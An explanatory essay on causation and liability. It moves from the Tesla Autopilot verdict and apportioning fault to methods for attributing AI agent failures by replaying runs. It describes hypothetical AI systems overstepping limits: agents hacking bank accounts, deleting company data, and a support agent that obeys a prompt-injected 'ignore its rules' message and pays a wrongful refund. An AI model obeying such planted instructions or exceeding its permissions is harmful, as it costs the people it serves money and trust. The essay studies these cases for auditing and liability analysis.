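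John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, published a large study of this kind in 2021. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In some runs it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and in others the driver who had to respond:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
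|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started it | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who responded | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because drivers who start fatal crashes are often speeding, drunk or running a red light, and replacing them with almost any law-abiding driver would remove the danger. McGee was such a driver, and a simulation that replaced him would only confirm what he had admitted.

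The second row concerns whether a good human driver would have done as well. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a simulated human in reconstructed crashes, with each replacing the driver who had to respond. The human model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

The model assumes a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is always watching the hazard. Its reaction times come from data on how people respond in real road conflicts. No real driver is like this for a whole journey, so the model sets a demanding standard. Compared with this model rather than an average driver, a human driver's mistakes seem to matter more to the outcome, and a machine's successes seem to matter less.

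Neither study replaces the software and keeps the original driver, which is the comparison that matters most for Tesla. An engineer would have to model how McGee would have reacted to a warning. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a warning makes him look up, that he takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, and that he then brakes hard at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity:

| Warning before impact | Result at 62 mph |
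|---|---|
| 4 seconds | stops about 13 metres short of the SUV |
| 3 seconds | hits it at about 31 mph |
| 2 seconds | hits it at about 54 mph |
| 1.5 seconds or less | hits it at 62 mph |

If he took 2.5 seconds to react, a warning 4 seconds before impact would give the result in the second row instead of the first. A one-second difference in the assumed reaction time would therefore change whether the warning prevents the crash. Running the simulation thousands of times with different reaction times would give the proportion of runs in which he stops. PN must also account for the chance that he would ignore the warning, which his 23 strikeouts suggest was considerable.

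### One third of the fault

The jury found Tesla liable and assigned it 33% of the fault. It assigned the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury did not publish a probability for any safeguard. Tesla's share of the fault determined how much compensation it owed. According to Tesla, the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and he won 33% of that, or $23.1 million (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Benavides Leon's estate won $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

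In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July several business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the groups supporting Tesla, still listed the case as pending.

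The 33% cannot be the probability that Tesla's design caused the crash. In a precedent that Tesla quoted, Florida's Supreme Court held that a judge must rule for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". If the jurors had thought there was only a 33% chance that a better design would have prevented the crash, they should have awarded nothing.

Suppose instead that an attentive driver would certainly have prevented the crash, and so would a better system. PN is then 100% for both the driver's inattention and the system's design, for a total of 200%. Shares of fault, by contrast, must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another.

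A somewhat lower PN would not have reduced the award either. If the jurors had thought it only 60% likely that a better system would have prevented the crash, Angulo would still have been entitled to 33% of his losses, because the ordinary standard of proof treats a claim that is 60% likely as proved. The 33% reflects a further judgement about how badly each party behaved.

This distinction affects how to read the arguments on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages partly because the jury found McGee primarily responsible. That objection is relevant to blame but is not evidence against causation, since the software can have a PN of 1 even if the driver bears 67%, or even 90%, of the responsibility.

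### Dividing responsibility with a formula

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate shares from data. The method extends the four types of people described earlier to cases with two suspected causes. It first assigns shares for each type of person, as if the type were known. It then averages these shares, weighting each type by its probability given that the person had both exposures and came to harm. The result is called the average causal responsibility of each factor.

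The main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In a Norwegian study from 1986, the lung cancer rate per 10,000 people was 12 for those with neither exposure, 95 for those who only smoked, 67 for those who were only exposed to asbestos, and 451 for those with both.

Luo and colleagues assume no confounding and monotonicity, so neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The 451 patients with both exposures must then belong to five types. The data don't fix the size of each type, but they do set limits. The two right-hand columns show the extremes:

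| Type of patient | Share for smoking | Share for asbestos | Fewest harmed by either alone | Most harmed by either alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both exposures | 50% | 50% | 301 | 356 |
| Harmed by smoking only | 100% | 0% | 83 | 28 |
| Harmed by asbestos only | 0% | 100% | 55 | 0 |
| Either exposure is enough | 50% | 50% | 0 | 55 |
| Harmed without either | 0% | 0% | 12 | 12 |

In the first extreme, smoking's total is 83 plus half of 301, or 233.5 patients. In the second, it is 28 plus half of 411 (356 + 55), which is also 233.5. Smoking's average share is therefore 233.5/451, or about 52%, at both extremes and everywhere between them. Asbestos gets about 46%, and background risk gets the remaining 3% or so.

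The unknown sizes cancel because of how the rule splits responsibility. Moving from one extreme to the other takes 55 patients from each of the two "only" rows and adds 55 to each of the two 50–50 rows. The total stays the same because a pair of patients with shares of 100% and 0% contributes as much as a pair with 50% each.

The same assumptions give a separate PN for each factor. Without smoking, 67 of the 451 would still have had cancer, so PN for smoking is 1 − 67/451, or about 85%. For asbestos it is 1 − 95/451, or about 79%. The two PNs add up to 164%, while the responsibility shares and the background add up to 100%.

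The 50–50 rule is a choice, and the data cannot justify it. For two causes it matches the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that some analysts also use to divide an outcome among an AI agent's steps. Luo and colleagues try other rules on the same figures:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| More weight on background risk | 33% | 30% | 37% |
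| More blame for smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| More blame for the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

The last two rules give ranges because the unknown sizes no longer cancel. The ranges are only about one percentage point wide, whereas changing the rule moves smoking's share by up to 30 points. The choice of rule therefore affects the result much more than the statistical uncertainty does, and Luo and colleagues leave that moral choice to others.

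Courts sometimes assign full responsibility to one cause instead of dividing it. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a case about a fatal cancer linked to asbestos, exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18% over background exposure, so the attributable fraction was about 0.15. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had "materially increased the risk".

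The method fits the Tesla case poorly. If an attentive driver and a better system would each have prevented the crash, both failures were necessary for it, and the method assigns each party 50%. The jury assigned 33% to Tesla and 67% to McGee, a split that requires a rule treating McGee's conduct as worse. Another measure, the degree of responsibility, would give each party the full score, so it would not divide responsibility between them.

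The method also assumes that neither factor influences the other. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers like McGee less attentive, so the design may have caused part of the driver's failure. An equal split would attribute that part to the driver. Monotonicity is also doubtful. Tesla argued that cars braking for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other crashes. If so, leaving the feature out prevents some harm.

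### How people assign causes and fault

In practice, jurors assign shares by judgement. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American volunteers to find out what influences such judgements. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

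In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second varied how much the AI decided for itself, with 52 to 56 people in each group. The last column gives the difference between the two ratings in standard deviations:

| What the AI decided | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 0.52 |
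| The method | 80 | 51 | 0.69 |
| The method and the goal | 78 | 48 | 0.58 |

Letting the AI choose the method reversed the ranking, but also letting it choose the goal made no significant further difference. The effects on blame were similar. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 47, an effect size of 0.96.

Participants also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user ordered the hacking, they put this at about 24 out of 100 without the user and 22 without the AI, which was not a significant difference. In effect, they gave each party a but-for probability of nearly 0.8, but they rated the user as much more of a cause. Like the lawyers' standard tests, their ratings of causation took into account more than whether the loss depended on each party, probably also who had intended the harm and who was in control.

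The ratings also depended on how many parties the story mentioned. In another experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user asked only for money, as before, but the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's rating but hardly changed the AI's. So a lawyer may reduce a client's apparent role by adding another party to the story, without disputing what the client did.

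Swapping the roles gave a different result. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking, participants rated the person who did the hacking at about 83 and the AI at about 57. People seem to expect humans, but not software, to refuse such an order. All five experiments used versions of one story, and nobody had to agree on a verdict with other jurors, so the effects may differ in size at a trial.

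Experiments using stories about cars have had mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the human more when a human and an automated driver shared control and both made mistakes. The Miami jury also assigned more blame to the human, but one verdict is weak evidence of a pattern. In other experiments, people blamed automated drivers more.

A real jury cannot assign fault to the software, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who gets the blame that jurors would otherwise put on the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories about generative AI, such as a scam using a cloned voice or an AI agent that deleted a company's data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI.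 About 36% of those who passed the attention check gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user, rather than all going to the company that deployed it. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's share grew in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or user gained more than rescaling would have given them.

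Leaving out the AI can reduce the victim's compensation, as one participant's answers show. The participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the award would be $75,000. It would have been $90,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share.

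The shares were also imprecise. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A party with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical features, their shares were within 10 percentage points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the shares had been shuffled at random. People can rank parties by fault much more consistently than they can assign percentages, so a court has little reason to treat 33% as meaningfully different from 40%.

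Such small differences can nevertheless decide a case. Under one common rule, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss receives $51,000, and a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about a rule with a threshold and others about rules without one, and then asked everyone to divide the fault a third time. They wanted to know whether jurors would adjust their findings to help the victim:

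| Rule explained to participants | Change in findings that favour the victim (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the victim from payment | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| 50% fault bars the victim from payment | 4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| A company with any fault can owe everything | 0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| A company with 51% of the fault can owe everything | 6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |
| All four combined | 3.9 | 0.3 to 7.6 |

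No single rule had a clear effect, though the combined result suggests a small one. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants who had not learned of it. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the story.

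The study may understate the effect in court. Many participants had started well away from the threshold, so they had no reason to move, and none had met an injured person. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis of real verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where that bars payment. But that analysis compared states, so other differences between them could explain the result.

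Florida adopted such a bar in 2023 for people more than 50% at fault for their own injuries. It did not affect Angulo, who was a bystander. But if a driver in McGee's position were injured in a crash today and a jury put his fault at 67%, he would receive nothing from the manufacturer, even if a better system would certainly have kept him safe.

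## An AI agent that pays a wrongful refund

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools. Its behavior is easier to study than George McGee's because an investigator can restart the agent at any step and let it continue, while nobody could put McGee back in his car to see how he would have reacted to a warning. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for doing this and illustrates it with a customer-support agent.

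A customer sends the agent a message containing an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, pays the refund and writes a confirmation. Its trace, which records, in order, the model calls, tool calls and results, contains all four steps. The retailer wants to know which of them caused the loss.

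Shah calls it "a category error" to blame the payment step, because it only carried out a decision the agent had already made. The payment is still a but-for cause, since blocking it would have prevented the loss. But the agent could easily have refused the refund while it was deciding, and was very unlikely to change course afterwards. If the retailer replaced only its payment tool, the agent would still obey instructions from strangers.

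### Asking another model to find the step

The easiest way to find the deciding step is to ask another language model to pick it out from the trace. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, annotators marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method found that step in about 14% of runs.

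Newer models do better but still often miss the marked step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on part of the benchmark. The models found the marked step in 43–52% of the short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25–39% of the long ones, which averaged 29. There were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on all 184 runs. With simple prompts, these models found the step in 15–38% of runs. The best result was 53%, using a method that first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones.

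Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its creators replayed a successful run up to a certain step, inserted an error, and kept the new run only if it failed, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues got 64–72% with simple prompts and 80% with their own method.

Inserted errors may just be easier to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier to score each step without seeing the rest of the run. On 311 runs from one of the agent systems in the benchmark, it found the inserted error every time, whereas three language models found it in 56–59% of runs. The classifier couldn't compare the faulty step with earlier ones, so it must have picked up on wording. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted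 errors but only 20% of the mistakes that agents had made on their own. The language model GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own mistakes.

An auditor has to deal with mistakes that agents make on their own, so the lower scores on Who&When are probably the better guide. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes this, arguing that scores are low largely because benchmarks assume each failure has a single cause, when several steps are often plausible answers.

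The source of an agent's action can also depend on which part of the action is being traced. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a booking. The agent's reason for cancelling came from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it took the booking number from the customer's original request. Even when told which of these to trace, the best general-purpose model found the right source in only 60% of cases, and the researchers' own system did so in 65%.

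### Re-running the agent

Shah treats a run as a causal model. At each step, the agent reads text that includes its instructions and all earlier results, and chooses an action partly at random. A tool then returns a result. At the end, the investigator's rule scores the outcome between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent paid a wrongful refund.

The investigator can change a step in five ways:

| Change | Example in the refund case |
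|---|---|
| Redraw the action | let the agent decide again |
| Force an action | make the agent refuse |
| Replace a tool's result | show that the refund period has expired |
| Edit what the agent has read | delete the planted instruction |
| Swap the model from that step on | let a safer model take over |

The agent then continues from the changed step. Deleting the planted instruction tests whether the customer's message was a but-for cause of the refund, and swapping the model tests whether the retailer's choice of model was one.

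Shah finds the deciding step by redrawing. The investigator keeps everything before a step as it was, lets the agent choose again at that step and all later ones, and repeats this many times. Suppose that an agent that reads this message decides on a refund 30% of the time, and always pays once it has decided:

| First step redrawn | Runs that end in a wrongful refund | Change from the actual run (percentage points) |
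|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | −70 |
| Decide | 30% | −70 |
| Pay | 100% | 0 |
| Confirm | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the look-up also redraws the decision that follows, so the look-up seems as important as the decision even though it had no influence on it. Shah therefore selects the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, because letting the agent choose again after it no longer saves the money.

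This rule works here because the payment follows automatically from the decision. If the agent decided to pay but then refused 2% of the time, the step the rule selects would depend on the number of re-runs. With 50 re-runs, the effect of redrawing the payment would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from zero, and the rule would select the decision. With 1,000, the effect would be clear and the rule would select the payment.

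The rule can also fail to identify a cause. If the planted instruction fooled the agent every time, redrawing the decision would always produce another refund, and the rule would assign every step an effect of zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calls this zero "the absence of a measurement". To measure the instruction's influence, the investigator would have to delete the instruction rather than redraw the decision.

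The 70-point effect compares one attempt by the agent with another attempt by the same agent, but a court would want to compare the agent with a safer agent or a human employee. The effect therefore isn't the probability that the AI system caused the refund either.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) forces a corrected action instead of sampling the agent's action again. A language model proposes three small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%). On three of the four sets of tasks, however, a model predicted the result of the correction because it couldn't be run, so the method again relied on a model's judgement. Forcing a correction also can't distinguish the step where the agent decides to give the refund from the step where it pays it, since blocking either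 one prevents the refund.

Re-running the agent requires a safe copy of its surroundings, because otherwise each attempt could pay out more money. Shah uses imitation tools and does not cover real ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, add that Shah tested the method on only two invented causal models and did not report how often a replay matched the original run.

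### When two steps fail together

Suppose the retailer's system pays a wrongful refund only if the agent both accepts the planted instruction and skips a fraud check. Shah tested a case like this, using an invented model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. A further step has no influence. The correct total that Shah gives, 0.91, implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

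| Steps kept as they happened | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Only one of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the effects of redrawing from each step overstates their combined effect. Redrawing from the first step lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91.

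The Shapley value, the formula behind the equal split between smoking and asbestos, avoids this double counting. The investigator starts with both steps redrawn and restores them to what actually happened, one at a time, in every possible order. A step's share is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of a bad outcome, averaged over the orders. Restoring the fraud check raises the probability by 0.21 if it comes first (from 0.09 to 0.30) and by 0.70 if it comes second (from 0.30 to 1), so its share is 0.455. The other step gets the same share. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

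With 10 steps there are 1,024 combinations of steps to keep or redraw, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Shah therefore samples random orders within a fixed budget, which makes the shares less precise.

A Shapley share, like the jury's 33% in the Tesla case, is not a probability of necessity (PN). If the agent had redone only the fraud check, it would have got the check right 70% of the time and prevented the refund, so PN for that step is 0.70 compared with a fresh attempt. The same is true of the other step. Both shares in the test are below one half, so a tribunal that treated them as PNs would wrongly conclude that neither step was probably a cause. If either step alone had been enough to cause the refund, as can happen when several agents are involved, the shares would again be equal, but neither step would pass the but-for test.

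### Fresh luck or the same luck

The look-up had the same effect as the decision in the refund example because the later steps were free to turn out differently. Mahale shows how serious this problem is with a chain of four steps, each of which takes the value 0 or 1:

1. An idle step, which is a coin toss that influences nothing.
2. A retrieval, which is also a coin toss.
3. Another idle step.
4. A tool call, which copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value 10% of the time.

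The outcome is the average of the values of the retrieval and the tool call. In the actual run, the four steps had the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

Suppose the investigator redraws the first idle step and uses new random draws for every later step. The retrieval is then 1 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, the tool call usually follows it, and the average outcome is 0.5. The idle step therefore appears to have an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same figure. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so the investigator could not tell them apart by repeating the test.

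The investigator can instead use common random numbers, giving the later steps the same random draws as in the actual run. This matches the definition of a counterfactual more closely, since only one draw changes. If the investigator redraws the first idle step, the retrieval's coin toss comes out as 1 again, nothing else changes, and the effect is 0. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, it becomes 0 half the time. When it does, the tool call also becomes 0, because its draw makes it copy the retrieval, so the average outcome falls to 0.5.

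One can also divide this effect in two. The direct effect is the change in the outcome from redrawing a step while holding all later steps at what they actually did. The mediated effect is the rest, which comes from changes in what the later steps do. If the tool call stays at 1, redrawing the retrieval gives an outcome of 1 or 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25 and the mediated effect is also −0.25:

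| Step | Effect with fresh draws | Effect with the same draws | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With common random numbers, idle steps show an effect of exactly 0, but a step that contributed to the harm can show 0 too. In one run in ten, the tool call's draw makes it take the opposite value to the retrieval. The outcome is then the average of 1 and 0 whatever the retrieval does, so redrawing the retrieval has an effect of exactly 0. The retrieval's direct effect in such a run is still 0.25 in size, but the tool call cancels it. Mahale found such a draw in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call count equally towards the outcome. Even so, an investigator who sees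 a zero in a single run can't conclude that the step did nothing.

Direct and mediated effects also need careful interpretation. In the example, the direct effect depends partly on runs in which the retrieval is 0 and the tool call stays at 1, which the agent would produce only 10% of the time. The two effects can also oppose each other. Mahale describes a retrieval that supports approving an application but also makes a later check raise a flag. If the direct effect in such a case is −0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.40, the total effect is 0.30 and the mediated "share" of the total is 133%. An expert who reported that percentage would mislead the court.

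Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of the chain. The rule selected the tool call every time, but in 52 runs the retrieval had the largest effect under common random numbers. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the tool call is the last point at which the outcome could still change and the retrieval is the step whose own action made the difference. But the result weakens the claim that Shah's rule separates deciding from executing, because the executing step in this chain has a 10% chance of departing from the plan, which is enough for the rule to select it.

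### The same prompt, the same odds and three answers

Now suppose the retailer bought the agent from a supplier, whose standing instructions to the language model (the prompt) didn't warn it about instructions in customers' messages. The probability that the model decides on a wrongful refund is 0.3 with this prompt and 0.1 with a safer prompt that includes a warning. The retailer sues over one refund and asks whether the safer prompt would have prevented it.

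The investigator is much better placed than the court in a drug case, and can measure both probabilities as precisely as necessary by running each prompt thousands of times on the same message. PN is still not identified:

| Pairs of runs, per 1,000 | Most overlap | Independent draws | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with both prompts | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Refund only with the actual prompt | 200 | 270 | 300 |
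| Refund only with the safer prompt | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| No refund with either | 700 | 630 | 600 |
| **PN** | **0.67** | **0.9** | **1** |

Every column has 300 refunds with the actual prompt and 100 with the safer one. The columns differ in how the random draws of the two runs are paired, and the two probabilities don't determine that pairing.

The pairing can depend on software details that nobody chose for this purpose. A typical program lists the possible outputs and gives each a section of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. It then draws a random number and picks the output whose section contains it. When both runs use the same number, PN depends on the order of the list. If "refund" comes first with both prompts, numbers below 0.3 produce a refund with the actual prompt and numbers below 0.1 produce one with the safer prompt. This is the most overlap possible, and PN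 is 0.67. If "refund" comes first with the actual prompt but last with the safer one, only numbers above 0.9 produce a refund with the safer prompt, so no number produces a refund with both, and PN is 1. If the second run uses a new random number, PN is 0.9.

Real replies consist of many tokens (words or parts of words), each drawn separately by the model. Mahale simulated a single draw from a list of 32 tokens, using two sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. The best possible pairing produced the same token in 82% of cases. Reusing the random number produced the same token in 41% of cases when the list order was fixed, and in 9% when the list was sorted by probability. With longer lists, reusing the number produced a match in as few as 0.4% of cases, while the best pairing still produced one in 82%. An instruction to "use the same random numbers" therefore defines the imagined run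 only if it also specifies how to use them.

### Two views of a model's luck

In 2025, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues separately proposed a pairing called Gumbel-max. The program gives each possible token a random bonus, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If the bonuses are drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it. To simulate the run with a different prompt, the program keeps the bonuses from the actual run and changes only the probabilities.

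They argue for this method because it keeps the imagined text close to the actual text, which they consider useful for many purposes. A new token can replace the actual one only if the change of prompt raises the new token's probability by a larger factor than the actual token's. They call this property counterfactual stability. For a yes-or-no decision such as the refund, it amounts to monotonicity, which means that if the model refuses with the actual prompt, the same random draw can't make it pay with the safer one. PN is therefore 0.67, the lowest value the data allow.

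Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for the simpler method of running the model again with the other prompt and using the result. On this view, a language model is meant to be random, and the way a computer imitates randomness is not part of the model. For example, suppose a program uses the time of day and the date to produce its random numbers. If those numbers counted as part of the model, its hypothetical reply to a different prompt could change if we also supposed that the day was a Wednesday. Beckers regards such details as irrelevant. The outcome with the actual prompt then gives no information about the random draw with a different prompt, so PN is 0.9.

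The simpler method also works with any commercial model, including those that don't reveal their probabilities. Gumbel-max requires control over how the model draws its tokens, which an investigator who arrives after the harm will rarely have had. Other procedures also satisfy counterfactual stability and can give different answers. In one of Beckers's examples, the alternative prompt has two possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Gumbel-max changes these to 0.65 and 0.35, although nothing in the actual run supports the change.

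Redrawing can give a high PN to a prompt detail that has no effect on the probability of harm, which matters a great deal for liability. Suppose the alternative prompt only spells the retailer's name differently and leaves the probability of a wrongful refund at 0.3. Redrawing would avoid the refund in 70% of cases, so PN for the spelling is 0.7 and a court would find that the spelling probably caused the loss. Gumbel-max gives a PN of 0, which is surely right. The problem is worse for rarer harms. If a harm occurs in 1% of runs with either prompt, redrawing gives any such change of prompt a PN of 0.99.

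Beckers does offer a way to add counterfactual stability to the simpler method: exclude the replies that stability rules out and redraw from the rest. This lowers PN for the spelling to 0. But if the new spelling lowered the probability of a refund from 0.3 to 0.299, stability would no longer rule out a refusal, and PN would rise to 0.7. Such a small change in the risk should not affect the verdict so much.

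Gumbel-max avoids the absurd result for irrelevant changes by assuming that a safer prompt never turns a refusal into a refund. The model's outputs can't confirm that assumption, so Gumbel-max may not describe the model's randomness correctly. An expert should therefore report the whole range of PN, along with the value that each pairing gives. If a safer prompt reduces the probability of a refund to 0.1, the choice of pairing doesn't matter on a more-likely-than-not standard, because the whole range is above one half. If the safer prompt reduces it only to 0.2, PN could be anything from 0.33 to 1. Gumbel-max would give 0.33 and the supplier would win, while independent draws would give 0.8 and the retailer would win. No further test of the model could settle which value is right.

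## Agent runs that could not be reproduced exactly

Every test of the refund agent starts from a copy of the agent, restored to the point before a step. The investigator changes something and lets the copy continue. If the copy differs from the original and nobody notices, the investigator may blame the changed step for a difference that came from the copying. In November 2026 Pakhomov and Nijkamp published an experiment in which copies were wrong even though they had passed a strict check.

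### Copies that matched each other but not the original

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment where an agent completes tasks by calling tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the language model with a fixed script that always made the correct call and repeated any call that failed. The only randomness came from tool failures, which occurred in 5% of calls in one version and 20% in the other.

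At 24 points in these runs, they saved a snapshot and restored it five times. They checked the copies by their hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from data and that change if the data change. All the hashes matched. Each copy also started with the live run's seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. They then let the copies continue:

| Comparison | Mismatches at 5% failure (of 24) | Mismatches at 20% failure (of 24) |
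|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run from the start, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating every recorded step | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored copy, with the position in the random stream saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

A seed determines a long list of random numbers, which the program uses in order. The live run had used part of the list before the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record the run's position in the list, so every copy started again from the beginning.

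Suppose a tool call fails when its random number is below 0.2, and the list begins 0.71, 0.12, 0.55, 0.90, 0.43, 0.08. If the live run used three numbers before the snapshot, its next three calls get 0.90, 0.43 and 0.08, and the third call fails. A restored copy starts the list again and gets 0.71, 0.12 and 0.55, so its second call fails instead. The other four copies do the same, so comparing copies with one another missed the fault. The shared seed did not help the copies match the live run. If their tool failures had been unrelated to the live run's, about 11 and 20 of the 24 would have differed, close to the 9 and 20 that did.

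The problem did not show in the final grade because the script repeated failed calls, allowing up to ten attempts. At a 20% failure rate, ten failures in a row happen about once in ten million times, so the task ended the same way regardless of which calls failed.

A real agent might respond to a failure by taking a different action. For example, the refund agent might pay anyway when its fraud check times out, and the retailer would then lose money only in runs where that call timed out. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it can't show how often this happens.

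Many mismatches are harmless, however. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They executed the recorded code unchanged and compared the printed output, the database and the test result with the originals. With their best reconstruction of the original settings, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Ignoring the printed output reduced this difference from 26 runs to 4, because most of the mismatches were only in printed messages about when a login would expire.

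Even copies that passed all three checks could differ. One run had logged in 20 times, which produced 20 different access keys in one copy and the same key 20 times in the other. Liu and Lu then had each copy log out and use the first key to add a playlist. The first copy succeeded, but the second failed because logging out had cancelled its only key. A claim that a replay "matched" therefore means little unless the investigator reports what was compared.

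### Identical requests, different texts

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt even when it chooses no tokens at random. Temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so its output should be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text, but then 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

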